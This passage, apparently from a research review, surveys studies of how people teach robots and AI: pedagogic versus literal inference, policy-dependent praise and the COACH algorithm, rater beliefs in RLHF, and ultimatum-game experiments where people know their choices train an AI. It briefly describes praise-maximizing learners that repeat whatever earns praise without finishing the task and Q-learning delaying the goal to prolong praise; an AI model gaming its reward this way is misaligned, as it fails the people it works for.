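Their illustration is a robot that knows people may walk on the pavement but does not know whether they may walk on the grass. Suppose it starts with even odds. If grass is forbidden, everyone takes the pavement. If grass is allowed, a literal human has no reason to prefer either surface and takes the pavement half the time. A literal robot that sees someone on the pavement therefore computes

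P(grass allowed | pavement) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × 1) = 1/3

A pedagogic human who may walk on the grass always does so, to show that it is allowed. A pedagogic robot expects this, so when it sees someone on the pavement, it puts the probability that grass is allowed at 0. If the person was literal and took the pavement even though grass was allowed, the robot is certain and wrong. A literal robot makes a milder mistake when a pedagogic human takes the pavement. It still puts the probability that grass is allowed at one third, when the human's choice shows that it is not.

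A simple penalty for each mistake is the square of the gap between the robot's probability that grass is allowed and the truth, which is 1 if grass is allowed and 0 if it is forbidden. The penalties, averaged over both possible truths, are as follows.

| Human | Robot | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 0 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0.056 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.167 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 0.250 |

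Both robots guess "forbidden" after seeing someone on the pavement, so they would tie if only the best guess counted. They differ in how confident they are, which matters if the robot has to decide whether to ask.

### The proof and its limits

Milli and Dragan proved that this order holds in any game where the human and robot share a payoff. Let U(H, R) be the average payoff when human H works with robot R. Then

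U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1)

Each step follows from a definition:

1. R1 is the best possible robot for the pedagogic human, so replacing it with R0 cannot raise the payoff. This gives U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0).
2. The pedagogic human does at least as well with the literal robot as the literal human does, or the teaching would not be helping. This gives U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0).
3. R0 is the best possible robot for the literal human, so replacing it with R1 cannot raise the payoff. This gives U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1).

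A literal robot with a pedagogic human always does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal human. The proof requires only that people do no worse than they would by ignoring the robot, so they don't have to be perfect teachers.

Milli and Dragan took this to mean that the literal assumption is safer. It is safer in the sense that the literal robot's two payoffs lie between the pedagogic robot's best and worst. But a designer usually has to choose one robot for a mixed group of people, and the better choice depends on how many of them teach and how much their teaching conveys. In the grass example, the literal robot has the lower average penalty if fewer than 60% of people teach, and the pedagogic robot does if more teach. In a task where teaching conveys a great deal that a literal robot would miss, the pedagogic robot could be the better choice even if only a few people teach.

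### The test on 60 people's demonstrations

Milli and Dragan tested both robots on the data from Ho and colleagues' tile experiment. Each robot watched a person's moves and guessed which of the eight rules applied. As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching.

The literal robot also did slightly better with people who were trying to teach, where the pedagogic robot should have had the advantage, although the difference was not statistically significant. The pedagogic robot used a formula from cognitive science, with settings that earlier researchers had chosen to match human demonstrations. When Milli and Dragan replaced the participants with simulated people who followed that formula exactly, the pedagogic robot did better. The problem was therefore that real teachers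 did not follow the formula.

Milli and Dragan explain this by differences in how much people teach. The literal formula was the better fit for 89.7% of people in the "doing" group, but the pedagogic formula was the better fit for only 70.0% of those in the "teaching" group. When they simulated a group with this 70–30 mix, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. They also tried a formula in which each person teaches on only some moves. The pedagogic robot was right 97% of the time when everyone taught on half their moves, but 90% of the time when each person taught on their own estimated share, so the variation between people lowered accuracy more than the average amount of teaching did.

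This explains only part of the result, because even at 90% the pedagogic robot would still have outperformed the literal one. Milli and Dragan concluded that people also depart from the pedagogic formula in ways nobody had identified, and that the literal robot handles these departures better.

The participants were also teaching another person, not a robot. A human observer might recognize a loop over safe tiles as deliberate emphasis, and people who expect this may teach differently from people addressing software. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots. In three of them, the robot's responses made it seem to be learning when it was not, and people still exaggerated their actions and adjusted their timing for it, so their teaching followed a mistaken impression of the learner.

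People's ideas about how to teach a robot also vary widely. For *Teaching is a Process* (2026), Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots at three stages of learning and asked how they would help. Some would have demonstrated the task, while others would have corrected the robot's movements, given it rewards and penalties, supplied a map or left it alone. The participants only described what they would do, but their answers support the view that a single formula for how people teach will fit many of them badly.

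### When a better model of people infers goals worse

One possible remedy is to give the pedagogic robot a more accurate model of people. Milli and Dragan tried this with the formula in which people teach on only some of their moves. This formula predicted participants' behavior much better than either of the original formulas, but the robot's inferences about the rules did not improve.

They then proved that a model can be better at predicting what people do and worse at inferring what they want. In a version of their example, nine people each take one of three routes. Of the three people with goal A, two take route 1 and one takes route 2. Of the six with goal B, two take route 2 and four take route 3. One model predicts these proportions exactly. A second model predicts them correctly for goal A but swaps them for goal B, with two-thirds of those people on route 2 and one-third on route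 3.

The first model is clearly the better predictor of behavior. But both models identify the goal correctly from routes 1 and 3, so only route 2 separates them. For someone on that route, the first model gives even odds and the second gives goal B a two-thirds chance. Two of the three people on route 2 really do have goal B. The second model gives the three true goals a combined probability of ⅓ × ⅔ × ⅔, or 0.148, compared with 0.125 for the first. (The paper prints one factor of ⅔ too many here, apparently by mistake.)

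The less accurate model reaches the better conclusion because both models start by treating the two goals as equally likely, when goal B is twice as common. Its error about behavior cancels the error in the starting odds. With the right odds, the first model would also give goal B a two-thirds chance. The example shows that correcting one assumption can make a system's conclusions worse if another is still wrong, though it doesn't count against accurate models in general. Developers who check their model of people only by how well it predicts behavior would miss this problem.

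### When a literal robot cannot be corrected

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, defend robots that expect people to teach. They point out that a literal robot can start with a belief so strong that nothing the person does will change the outcome.

In their example, a human and a robot take turns adding blocks to a structure. One block already stands on top of another, and two more are needed. The human wants either both of them at the side, or one at the side and one on top. Suppose the robot begins with a 25% probability that the human wants both at the side. The human places a block at the side. A literal robot reasons that a person with this goal would always do so, and that a person with the other goal would do so half the time:

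P(both at the side | side) = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × ½) = 0.40

The other shape still seems more likely, so the robot puts the last block on top. If the human had started with a block on top, the shape would already have been wrong. The human therefore has no first move that leads to the shape they want, and this is true whenever the robot's starting probability for that shape is below one-third. A pedagogic robot assumes that someone who wanted a block on top would have put it there to make their goal clear. It takes the block at the side as proof that the human wants both at the side, and builds the right shape whatever its starting probability.

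This is the same inference that went wrong on the pavement. In the block example, a literal human who wants one block on top will place the first one at the side half the time, and the pedagogic robot will then build the wrong shape. With the 25% starting probability, the pedagogic robot fails 37.5% of the time if everyone is literal and never if everyone teaches. The literal robot fails 25% of the time in both cases, so the pedagogic robot does better when more than a third of people teach. In the grass example, more than 60% had to.

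Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that a pedagogic robot gives people more control over the outcome even if its model of them is inaccurate. This is true for people who know how the robot interprets their moves, because they always have a move that works. Knowing how the literal robot interprets their moves would not help them. But a first-time user who puts a block at the side without thinking about the robot does not have this advantage. The proof also covers only tasks where sending a clear signal has no downside for the human, unlike the paperclip example. The paper tests its method in simulation, without human participants.

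A system could also let the human and the assistant develop a convention over time. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies repeated games in which both learn how to act, and provides algorithms that are guaranteed to bring them close to the best joint result if the human follows the paper's algorithm. *AssistanceZero* (2025) extended assistance games from about ten or fewer possible reward settings to around 10^400, which is closer to the range of goals that real users have. To keep the problem manageable, it assumes that a person's behavior depends only on the current situation and their goal, which excludes users who change their behavior after seeing how the assistant responded earlier.

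### Training people to demonstrate

Milli and Dragan suggested that helping people teach may be better than building robots that make stronger assumptions about them. Several recent studies have tried giving this help to people who record demonstrations for robot arms.

In *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025), Hou, Eiben and their colleagues had 26 people use a joystick to teach a simulated arm to push a cube past an obstacle. Participants first gave ten demonstrations from starting positions they chose. The robot then requested ten more. For half the participants, these requests began near the goal and moved gradually farther away. For the others, the robot requested demonstrations in situations where it was most uncertain. Everyone then chose ten more starting positions without guidance.

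Eight of the 13 people who received the easy-to-hard requests noticed the pattern, and seven said they had adopted it. In the other group, only one of the 13 worked out what the robot was doing, and five changed their approach, often without understanding why the robot needed help in those places. Robots trained on the final demonstrations had a median success rate of 90% in the easy-to-hard group and 0% in the other.

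Most of that gap may have come from the software, because each group's demonstrations trained a different learning algorithm. The easy-to-hard algorithm had already done far better when both learned from the same expert's demonstrations. A fairer measure is each group's improvement after the requests, which had a median of 15 percentage points in the easy-to-hard group and zero in the other. The study had no group that practiced without requests, so practice could account for some of the gain.

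Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026) included such a group in *Training Humans to Teach Robots*. They first showed in simulation that a demonstration can succeed at the task and still teach the robot poorly. Every scripted demonstration picked up the object, but the robot's success rate depended on how consistent the demonstrations were. When the path, grip angle and timing were all consistent, the trained robot grasped the object 87.5% of the time. Varying only the path cut this to 10%, and varying only the grip angle or only the timing cut it to 2.5%.

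Twenty novices then recorded demonstrations by handling real objects while wearing a headset. Each first did 90 practice demonstrations. Ten of them practiced with visual guides that showed a corridor for the hand, the correct grip and a speed limit, and the other ten practiced without guides. The researchers then removed the guides, collected 30 new demonstrations from each person for each task, and trained a separate robot policy on each set.

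| Task, without guides | Trained group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting a prism, before training | 14% | 17% |
| Lifting a prism, after training | 75% | 15% |
| Lifting a cube, before training | 22% | 22% |
| Lifting a cube, after training | 91% | 25% |
| Placing two objects in a bowl in order, after training | 55% | 0% |
| Reaching around an obstacle, two months later | 48.5% | 24.5% |
| Lifting five kinds of fruit, two months later | 84.6% | 45.6% |

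The control group's 90 practice demonstrations had almost no effect on how well a robot learned from the group, which goes against the expectation that experienced users will give better lessons. The guided practice used only the prism, so the trained group learned something more general than one movement. When the researchers asked for demonstrations of two routes around the obstacle, the robots that learned from them used both, so the training had not limited people to a single path. However, Sun and colleagues tested only one robot and one learning algorithm, and experts had designed the guides for that setup.

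Different learners may need different demonstrations. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) reports this result for a robot hand that placed a mug. Among the sets of demonstrations recorded by novices, the set recorded with one kind of display was the weakest for a policy that learned from a three-dimensional scan of the scene, but the strongest for a policy that learned from key points on the hand and the object.

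Sun and colleagues' algorithm copied movements, and everyone agreed on the goal, so more uniform demonstrations were clearer without misrepresenting what anyone wanted. The same recordings could mislead a system that infers goals. If a robot takes demonstrations literally and watches someone follow the same path 30 times, it has good evidence that the person cares about the path, even though the person may only be doing what they were trained to do.

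## Trainers who reward progress rather than performance

A person can teach a task by praising or scolding the learner's attempts instead of demonstrating it. Dog trainers often give a treat for half a roll early on and later hold it back until the dog rolls all the way over. Half a roll is worth as much as it was before, but the dog can now do better. Feedback is *policy-dependent* when the trainer judges an action against how the learner has been behaving. Many algorithms that learn from praise assume that trainers do not do this.

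### The virtual dog

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested that assumption in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* by asking people to judge the same action after different histories. Participants recruited online trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After every step, they moved a slider whose labels ranged from a mild electric shock and scolding to praise and treats, and the software recorded their choice as a number from −50 to 50, with zero for doing nothing.

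The researchers told participants that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed them examples of each. Bad dogs walked straight through the green squares, alright dogs avoided them but took a longer route than necessary, and good dogs took the shortest route that avoided them. Each person then trained one dog for three rounds. The dog followed a script, so the feedback had no effect on it. It was bad, alright or good in the first two rounds, depending on the group, and alright in the third. Everyone therefore saw the same first step in the third round, with only the dog's earlier behavior differing between groups.

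| Dog's behavior in the first two rounds | Average feedback on the same later step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People whose dog had been bad tended to praise the step, and the others tended to punish it. The first group differed significantly from each of the other two (p < 0.01), which did not differ significantly from each other. Responses varied widely within every group, and MacGlashan and colleagues did not report how many people took part. Tiredness could explain why trainers in earlier studies gave less feedback as training went on, but it would not explain why one group praised the same step and another punished it.

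The results do not fit a pure comparison with past behavior either. In the middle group, the dog behaved the same way in all three rounds, so a trainer who judged only the change would have left the slider at zero in the third. Instead, this group gave the lowest average score of the three. They may have expected progress by then, or lost patience with a dog that had ignored them for two rounds.

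### Why a fixed reward is the wrong reading

Suppose a learner can choose among three actions that are worth 1, 5 and 7 points to its trainer. At first it picks the 1-point action three-quarters of the time and the 5-point action the rest of the time, for an average of 2 points. A trainer who rewards progress gives the 5-point action +3. Later, the learner discovers the 7-point action and chooses it and the 5-point action equally often, which raises its average to 6. The trainer now gives the 5-point action −1 and the 7-point action +1.

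An algorithm that treats praise as a fixed reward averages these numbers as if they were repeated measurements of the same thing. If the 5-point action received +3 twice and −1 once, its estimate is 1.67. The estimate for the 7-point action is only 1, so the algorithm goes back to the worse action. Further training could widen the gap, because a learner that always picked the 7-point action would make no further progress, and each zero from the trainer would lower that action's estimate. The trainer has been sincere and consistent, but this algorithm misinterprets the feedback.

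Something similar happened with a real robot. TAMER, a method that Knox and Stone introduced in 2008, learns to predict the trainer's feedback on each action and picks the action with the highest prediction. This assumes that feedback depends only on how good the action is, as the survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) explains. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a small wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a pink ball, giving it many rewards in quick succession, and to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once, and it moved forward. The single reward was smaller than TAMER had predicted, so TAMER lowered its prediction for staying still below its prediction for moving.

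Algorithms designed to maximize praise have a different problem, because they can learn to repeat whatever earns it without finishing the task. People seem to intend their praise as comments on individual actions rather than as rewards to maximize. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015) found that the first interpretation fit people's feedback better in two experiments with virtual animals, and Ho, Cushman and colleagues later drew the same distinction in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*. Comments on actions can still depend on the learner's history, so an algorithm that treats praise as a comment also has to account for what the trainer is comparing the action with.

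### Reading praise as an advantage

Reinforcement learning already had a quantity that behaves like the trainer's praise in the example, the *advantage*:

advantage of an action = value of the action − average value of the learner's usual choices

An action's value includes the rewards that will follow if the learner then acts as usual. The average weights each action's value by how often the learner picks that action in that situation. The 5-point action therefore has an advantage of 5 − 2 = +3 at first and 5 − 6 = −1 later. Once a learner always picks the same action, that action's advantage is zero, because its value equals the average.

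MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm around this idea and called it COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. COACH does not keep a running estimate of what each action is worth. It uses each piece of feedback to change how often the learner picks the action:

change in the learner's settings = step size × feedback × (direction that makes the action more likely) / (current probability of the action)

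Positive feedback makes an action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and zero leaves the learner as it is. The learner collects more feedback on the actions it tries more often, and the division corrects for this. In the example, +3 moves the learner toward the 5-point action. The later −1 moves it away again, and +1 moves it toward the 7-point action. When the praise stops, the learner keeps doing what it has learned.

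The trainer does not have to know the learner's average exactly. Building on earlier mathematical results, MacGlashan and colleagues showed that COACH settles on behavior that no small change would improve, provided that feedback on average equals the action's value minus some number. Any number works if it is the same for every action in a given situation. If a trainer is four points too harsh on every action, the extra harshness cancels out over many tries. COACH could therefore tolerate the impatience of the people whose dog stayed alright, if they were equally impatient with every step the dog might have taken.

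In a simulation, the researchers compared COACH with TAMER and Q-learning, a standard algorithm that maximizes total reward. A program supplied three kinds of feedback, and each algorithm ran 99 times with each kind on a grid with a goal and a row of squares to avoid.

- With rewards only for reaching the goal and penalties for the bad squares, Q-learning did well. TAMER could fail to learn, and COACH did poorly until the researchers let feedback affect earlier moves as well.
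- When every correct move also earned praise, TAMER did slightly better than COACH. Q-learning did poorly because it put off reaching the goal, which would have ended the praise.
- When the feedback was the advantage, COACH did best. TAMER made no progress in 29% of its runs, even after 100 attempts at the task, and Q-learning was still doing badly in 14%.

On the wheeled robot, COACH learned five behaviors in under two minutes each, such as following the ball or going back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviors but failed to learn the two that the trainer had built up piece by piece, partly because it kept forgetting what it had learned earlier.

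These tests provide little evidence of how COACH would do with ordinary trainers. The simulated feedback in the third comparison came from the same formula that COACH assumes, and the robot's trainer was one of the researchers, who deliberately reduced praise as the robot improved. The virtual dog's trainers lacked the researcher's knowledge, but their dog was not learning. Later work has still interpreted human feedback as an advantage. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to deep neural networks, and the review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the advantage as a better representation of such feedback than a reward.

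### Teachers who follow the learner's progress

Trainers who can use words change more than how much they praise. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) paired 104 teachers with 104 learners. The learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around the screen and collect colored shapes without seeing their values. The teacher could see the values and sent chat messages afterward. Each pair played ten levels, and the learner's score affected both players' bonuses.

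Sumers and colleagues sorted the messages into three kinds. Descriptive messages explained what was good or bad, for example that yellow objects were bad. Imperative messages named a better move, such as going to the top left, and evaluative messages praised or criticized what the learner had just done. Evaluative messages appeared in 63% of rounds, descriptive ones in 34% and imperative ones in 6%. Teachers mostly described at first and evaluated more as their learners' scores rose. When learners did badly on the sixth level, teachers went back to describing. This makes it less likely that they had moved toward evaluating because they were tired of writing explanations.

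The shift makes sense for a teacher, because a beginner who is told that a round went badly still has many possible reasons to consider, while a learner who already collects mostly the right shapes may need only confirmation. But the shift makes the later messages harder to use on their own. "Good job" refers to whatever the learner just did, so without a record of that behavior, the message could not be used to work out which shapes the teacher liked. A description of the valuable shapes can be understood without knowing how well the learner was playing.

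Both the dog trainers and these teachers had to judge the learner's ability from its behavior. A robot that learns from demonstrations gives its teacher even less evidence, because it may do nothing until the lesson is over. For *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019), Huang, Huang and colleagues built a learner that showed its current prediction during the lesson. They asked 87 people online to teach it to sort objects into three bins. Objects on an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects on an outer ring belonged in the bin with the same shape. When a teacher picked up an object, the learner moved toward the bin it predicted the teacher would choose.

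Everyone taught first without this display and then with it. Some learners started out strongly inclined to put everything in the nearest bin. Others could not use shape, so they could never learn the outer-ring rule. In both cases, the display led people to teach more outer-ring examples, where the learner was going wrong. The learners with the wrong starting belief sorted more accurately as a result. The learners that could not use shape became less accurate, and their teachers kept giving examples for longer before realizing that these learners could not learn the rule. For a third group of learners, which had no strong starting belief, the display made no difference to accuracy, but it gave teachers a better idea of what the learners knew.

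Practice could have contributed to some of these changes because the display always came second. Huang and colleagues chose this order because people who saw the display first would have carried what they learned into the lesson without it, and everyone had already completed a practice task.

They then repeated the experiment in person with 17 students and a robot that looked toward the bin it predicted. Only nine realized that its gaze was related to its predictions. The others thought it was watching the object or nodding. The nine who understood chose more useful examples and taught the robot better, while the gaze made no significant difference for the rest.

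### What labelers think the model can do

In RLHF, raters usually compare two behaviors instead of scoring one, which removes part of the problem. Actions worth 5 and 4 have advantages of +3 and +2 if the learner averages 2, and −1 and −2 if it averages 6. The first action is one point ahead either way, so a rater who becomes more demanding will still prefer it.

But a rater's view of the learner can also change what each action seems to be worth. Suppose a car can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff edge or a longer road well away from it. The short road is better for an excellent driver and much worse for a poor one. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, proposed a preference model that includes the rater's belief about how well the learner will behave:

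P(clip A preferred to clip B) = logistic(α × (S(A) − S(B)))

S is the sum of the advantages of the actions in a clip, with later actions counting for somewhat less. α sets how reliably the rater picks the clip with the higher sum. The formula resembles the standard one, but the rater calculates each advantage by imagining how the learner would behave. Common RLHF methods instead assume that raters add up the rewards within a clip, and a more recent alternative assumes that they compare each action with what a perfect learner could achieve. Dandekar and colleagues replaced the perfect learner with the one the rater has in mind.

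They give the example of a choice between a safe action worth 0 points and a risky one that leads to a second choice, where the learner either wins or loses 10 points. If the learner will make the right second choice 30% of the time, the risky action is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4, and the rater should prefer the safe one. If the learner will get it right 80% of the time, the risky action is worth +6. A rater who assumes perfect play will value the risky action at +10 and always prefer it, while one who underestimates a capable learner will train it to take the safe action and get 0 points.

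The best belief for a rater to hold about the learner's ability is therefore the one that leads the rater to give preferences that produce the best learner after training. This belief need not match the learner's current ability, which the training is supposed to improve. Assuming that the learner is perfect is right if the rater can give unlimited error-free preferences and the learner can represent any behavior. It can be wrong if the data or the learner is limited. Dandekar and colleagues acknowledge that finding the ideal belief may take knowledge that no rater has, such as exactly how the training algorithm works.

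They also proved a limit on how much one mistaken belief can lower the learner's performance:

performance with the mistaken belief ≥ best achievable performance − δ / (1 − γ)

δ is the size of the rater's error about the value of one action in one situation. The discount factor γ sets how much the next step's reward counts compared with the current one. If δ is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, the loss is at most 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5 points.

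The proof starts from the fact that the error matters only if it is large enough to make a worse action look best. The learner then takes that action whenever it is in that situation, and loses at most δ each time. Even if this happened at every step, the discounted losses would add up to δ + 0.9δ + 0.81δ and so on, or 10δ. With a γ of 0.99, the same error could lower performance by up to 50 points, so mistaken beliefs can do more harm in tasks where the distant future matters.

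The guarantee requires raters to follow the preference model without random error and compare single-step clips. It also requires the learner to obey every preference and store a separate choice for each situation. Chatbot training meets few of these conditions. In simulations where Dandekar and colleagues varied the rater's belief, learners usually did best when the belief was closest to the ideal, and often did worse when the rater assumed a perfect learner.

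They tested whether beliefs affect real people's preferences in a driving study that recruited 259 people, 146 of whom gave usable data. They primed one group to see the driving agent as safe and another to see it as unsafe, and compared both with a control group. The two primed groups' preferences differed significantly (p = 0.015), but still overlapped a great deal. Cliff's delta was 0.31, on a scale from 0 (both groups give the same spread of answers) to 1 (their answers do not overlap).

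Neither primed group differed significantly from the control group, so it is unclear whether reassurance, alarm or both shifted people's preferences. The study also lost 113 of its 259 recruits, so the remaining groups may have differed in other ways. Still, a simple intervention changed which driving people preferred. Developers could use similar priming to give raters an accurate idea of what a model can do, or to get the preferences they want by making the model look more capable than it is.

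### Mixing labels from different stages

RLHF developers often collect feedback in rounds, with a newer model each time. If raters reward progress, the same rating means different things in different rounds. They might give an early model's answer a thumbs-up because it is better than that model's usual work, then give a later model's answer a thumbs-down because it is worse than usual for that model, even though it is the better of the two answers. A reward model trained on both ratings, without data on which model wrote which answer, will rank the worse answer higher.

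Comparing two answers to the same prompt protects against a rising standard, but not against raters' changing beliefs about the model's ability. Suppose raters compare the safe and risky actions in two rounds of equal size, first when the model would choose correctly 30% of the time after training, and again when it would do so 80% of the time. Raters who are right about the model will all prefer the safe action in the first round and the risky one in the second. Each action wins half of the comparisons, so the standard formula makes the reward model score them equally, although every rater had a clear preference and was correct at the time.

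It is unclear how much this affects chatbots, because the experiments used a virtual dog, robots and driving. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* treats it as possible, but not established, that other signals judged against current behavior work the same way. Developers could check by mixing a few old answers into each new round of rating. If raters who have been working with a better model score the same answers lower than earlier raters did, their standard has probably risen.

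## Bargainers who know their choices will train an AI

The dog trainers could give or withhold praise without losing anything. In a bargaining game, feedback can cost people money, and the amount they give up to send it is some evidence of how much they care about what the AI learns.

In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, such as $10, with a responder, who accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder accepts, both receive their shares, and otherwise both get nothing. Since the first experiments in 1982, proposers have typically offered 40% to 50% of the money, and responders have often rejected offers below about 30%. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who expected this would offer almost nothing.

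In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) tested whether responders change their decisions when they know that an AI will learn from them. In five experiments, they told some responders that their choices would train an AI proposer and did not mention training to the others. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to the WashU press release *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Across the experiments, people who thought they were training an AI held out for fairer offers, whether or not they stood to benefit.

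### The price of a rejection

A year earlier, the group had described two experiments of this kind in detail in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023). Participants recruited online played 24 rounds as the responder, with $10 to split in each. Half the offers came from an AI and half from another person. Offers ranged from $1 to $6, and the researchers counted $1 to $3 as unfair. In every round, the training group saw a picture of a webcam and a reminder that the offer would train an AI. The researchers did not say how the AI would learn.

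The software drew one round at random and paid participants 5% of what they had earned in it. A participant who turned down a $3 offer therefore lost 15 cents if the software drew that round, and nothing otherwise. Someone who rejected all 12 unfair offers would have given up 5 cents on average, out of an expected bonus of 17.5 cents. Fairness cost players a few cents in these two experiments, not the "few bucks" described in the press release. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently with more to lose, since other studies have found that responders accept more unfair offers when the stakes are high.

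### Training for oneself, for others and for nobody

In the first experiment, with 213 people, the training group expected to meet the AI in a follow-up session within a few weeks. This group rejected more unfair offers than the control group (p = 0.01) and accepted fair ones about as often. The test statistics and group sizes imply a gap of about 0.36 standard deviations, so the two groups overlapped a great deal.

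These participants had a selfish reason to reject low offers. The researchers had told them that the bonus rate would rise to 15% in the follow-up session, so teaching the AI to offer more would be worth losing a few cents. To test this explanation, the researchers added a group to the second experiment who knew that only other participants would meet the AI.

| Who would meet the AI | Extra rejection of unfair offers, in standard deviations |
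|---|---|
| The trainer (first experiment) | 0.36 |
| The trainer (second experiment) | 0.62 |
| Other participants (second experiment) | 0.69 |

People training the AI for others rejected offers at least as often as people training it for themselves, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.69). People who would meet the AI received the same instructions in both experiments, so the difference between 0.36 and 0.62 gives an idea of how uncertain the estimates are. In the second experiment, both training groups also accepted fewer $4 offers than the control group, although the researchers had classed those offers as fair.

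Treiman and colleagues considered whether people were generous in the hope that others would return the favor. Another version of the experiment weakens this explanation. The team told some trainers that nobody in the study would meet the AI, and the results were very similar, according to TRIADS, the university data-science institute that funded the work. These trainers could still have imagined the AI being used elsewhere, but they had no reason to expect a benefit for themselves or other participants.

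The webcam picture complicates the comparison because the control group did not see it. Some trainers may have rejected low offers because they felt watched, not because they wanted to teach the AI. Showing the control group the same picture with a different caption would have separated these explanations.

### After the training ended

In the 2024 paper, Treiman and colleagues invited participants to play again and told them that their choices would not train an AI. People who had trained an AI before still rejected more unfair offers than people who had not. The researchers concluded that the behavior had become a habit.

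This result shows that the change carried over to one later session, but not how quickly it would fade over further sessions. Habit may explain the change, but people may instead have remembered turning down $3 the last time and wanted to be consistent, or unfair offers may have started to bother them more.

*Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught* provides some evidence that this kind of preference can change. Participants learned another person's preferences in the ultimatum game from feedback on their own choices. When that person disliked unequal splits in either direction, participants became more willing to reject offers that gave them the larger share, and this carried over to their own later decisions. Few people are naturally inclined to reject such offers, so the participants seem to have learned a standard of fairness.

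The explanation matters to anyone using the choices as data. If the later choices came from habit, they would be a poor guide to what people want. If the training had changed people's preferences, the later choices would be sincere and the earlier ones would be out of date. Either way, a developer could not restore people's original behavior just by announcing that the training was over.

### Intuition or calculation

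People's responses to an AI proposer reveal little about their reasons, because almost every reason leads to the same choice. People will reject a $2 offer whether they want better offers later, want to protect other players or are annoyed by it.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, separated these reasons by changing the AI's role. In three experiments, participants again accepted or rejected offers, but some knew that their choices would train an AI *responder*. In a follow-up session, either they or other participants would make proposals to this AI. Accepting a low offer would earn the participant money immediately and teach the AI to accept low offers, which would leave more for whoever made the proposals later.

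The participants training the AI rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues inferred that people rely more on intuition than on deliberation when they train an AI, since deliberating would have led them to accept. Kool similarly said in the 2024 press release that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences" and could be falling back on a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. But the control group in the proposer experiments presumably had the same tendency, so something about the training must have strengthened it or made people more willing to act on it.

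Inferring intuition from these choices also assumes that people who deliberate will try to make the most money. A participant could think carefully and decide that an AI should refuse a bad deal even if this lost them a few cents. That person could make the same choices as someone who reacted on instinct. Hurrying some participants and making others wait would test this more directly, because if rejections come from instinct, people should reject more when they have less time to think. The experiments do provide evidence against the idea that people train an AI mainly to increase their own earnings, the way recommender users might click strategically to improve their own feeds.

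### People who read the notice

Outside a laboratory, most people who supply training data get a single consent notice, which they may not read, rather than a reminder beside every choice. *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) tested how such notices affect people's behavior in the ultimatum game. The first of its two experiments varied whether people could opt into AI training and whether they could read about how their data would train an AI for future participants. Most people opted in, and most chose not to read the information.

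People who opted in without reading the information behaved much like those who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. Knowing that an AI would learn from them was therefore not enough to change people's choices. But the readers had chosen to read, so they may already have cared more about fairness or taken the task more seriously. In the second experiment, a detailed notice had about the same effect as a brief one, and people spent about as long reading each.

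The resulting data mix feedback from people who respond only to the offer with feedback from people who also respond to what they think the AI will learn. Developers cannot tell the two apart unless they record who read the notice. Treiman and colleagues recommend documenting these shifts in behavior and accounting for them.

### What an AI would learn from each kind of data

In *Opting In?* and the earlier papers, Treiman and colleagues treat the change as a problem for developers who want unbiased data on human preferences. The harm from this change would depend on the AI's role and how it learns. *Cognitive Models as Simulators* (2022) trained AI agents to play the ultimatum game against a computer model of human responders, and the agents learned to adapt to that model. An AI proposer trained on real people's choices should likewise adapt to the people in its data.

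Suppose an AI proposer learns how often people accept each offer, then picks the offer that earns it the most on average. The acceptance rates below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic, but they follow the pattern of the second experiment, in which people training an AI accepted fewer $4 offers and fewer unfair ones.

| Offer | Ordinary acceptance | AI's average earnings | Acceptance while training an AI | AI's average earnings |
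|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 20% | $1.80 | 10% | $0.90 |
| $2 | 35% | $2.80 | 20% | $1.60 |
| $3 | 60% | $4.20 | 40% | $2.80 |
| $4 | 90% | $5.40 | 75% | $4.50 |
| $5 | 98% | $4.90 | 98% | $4.90 |

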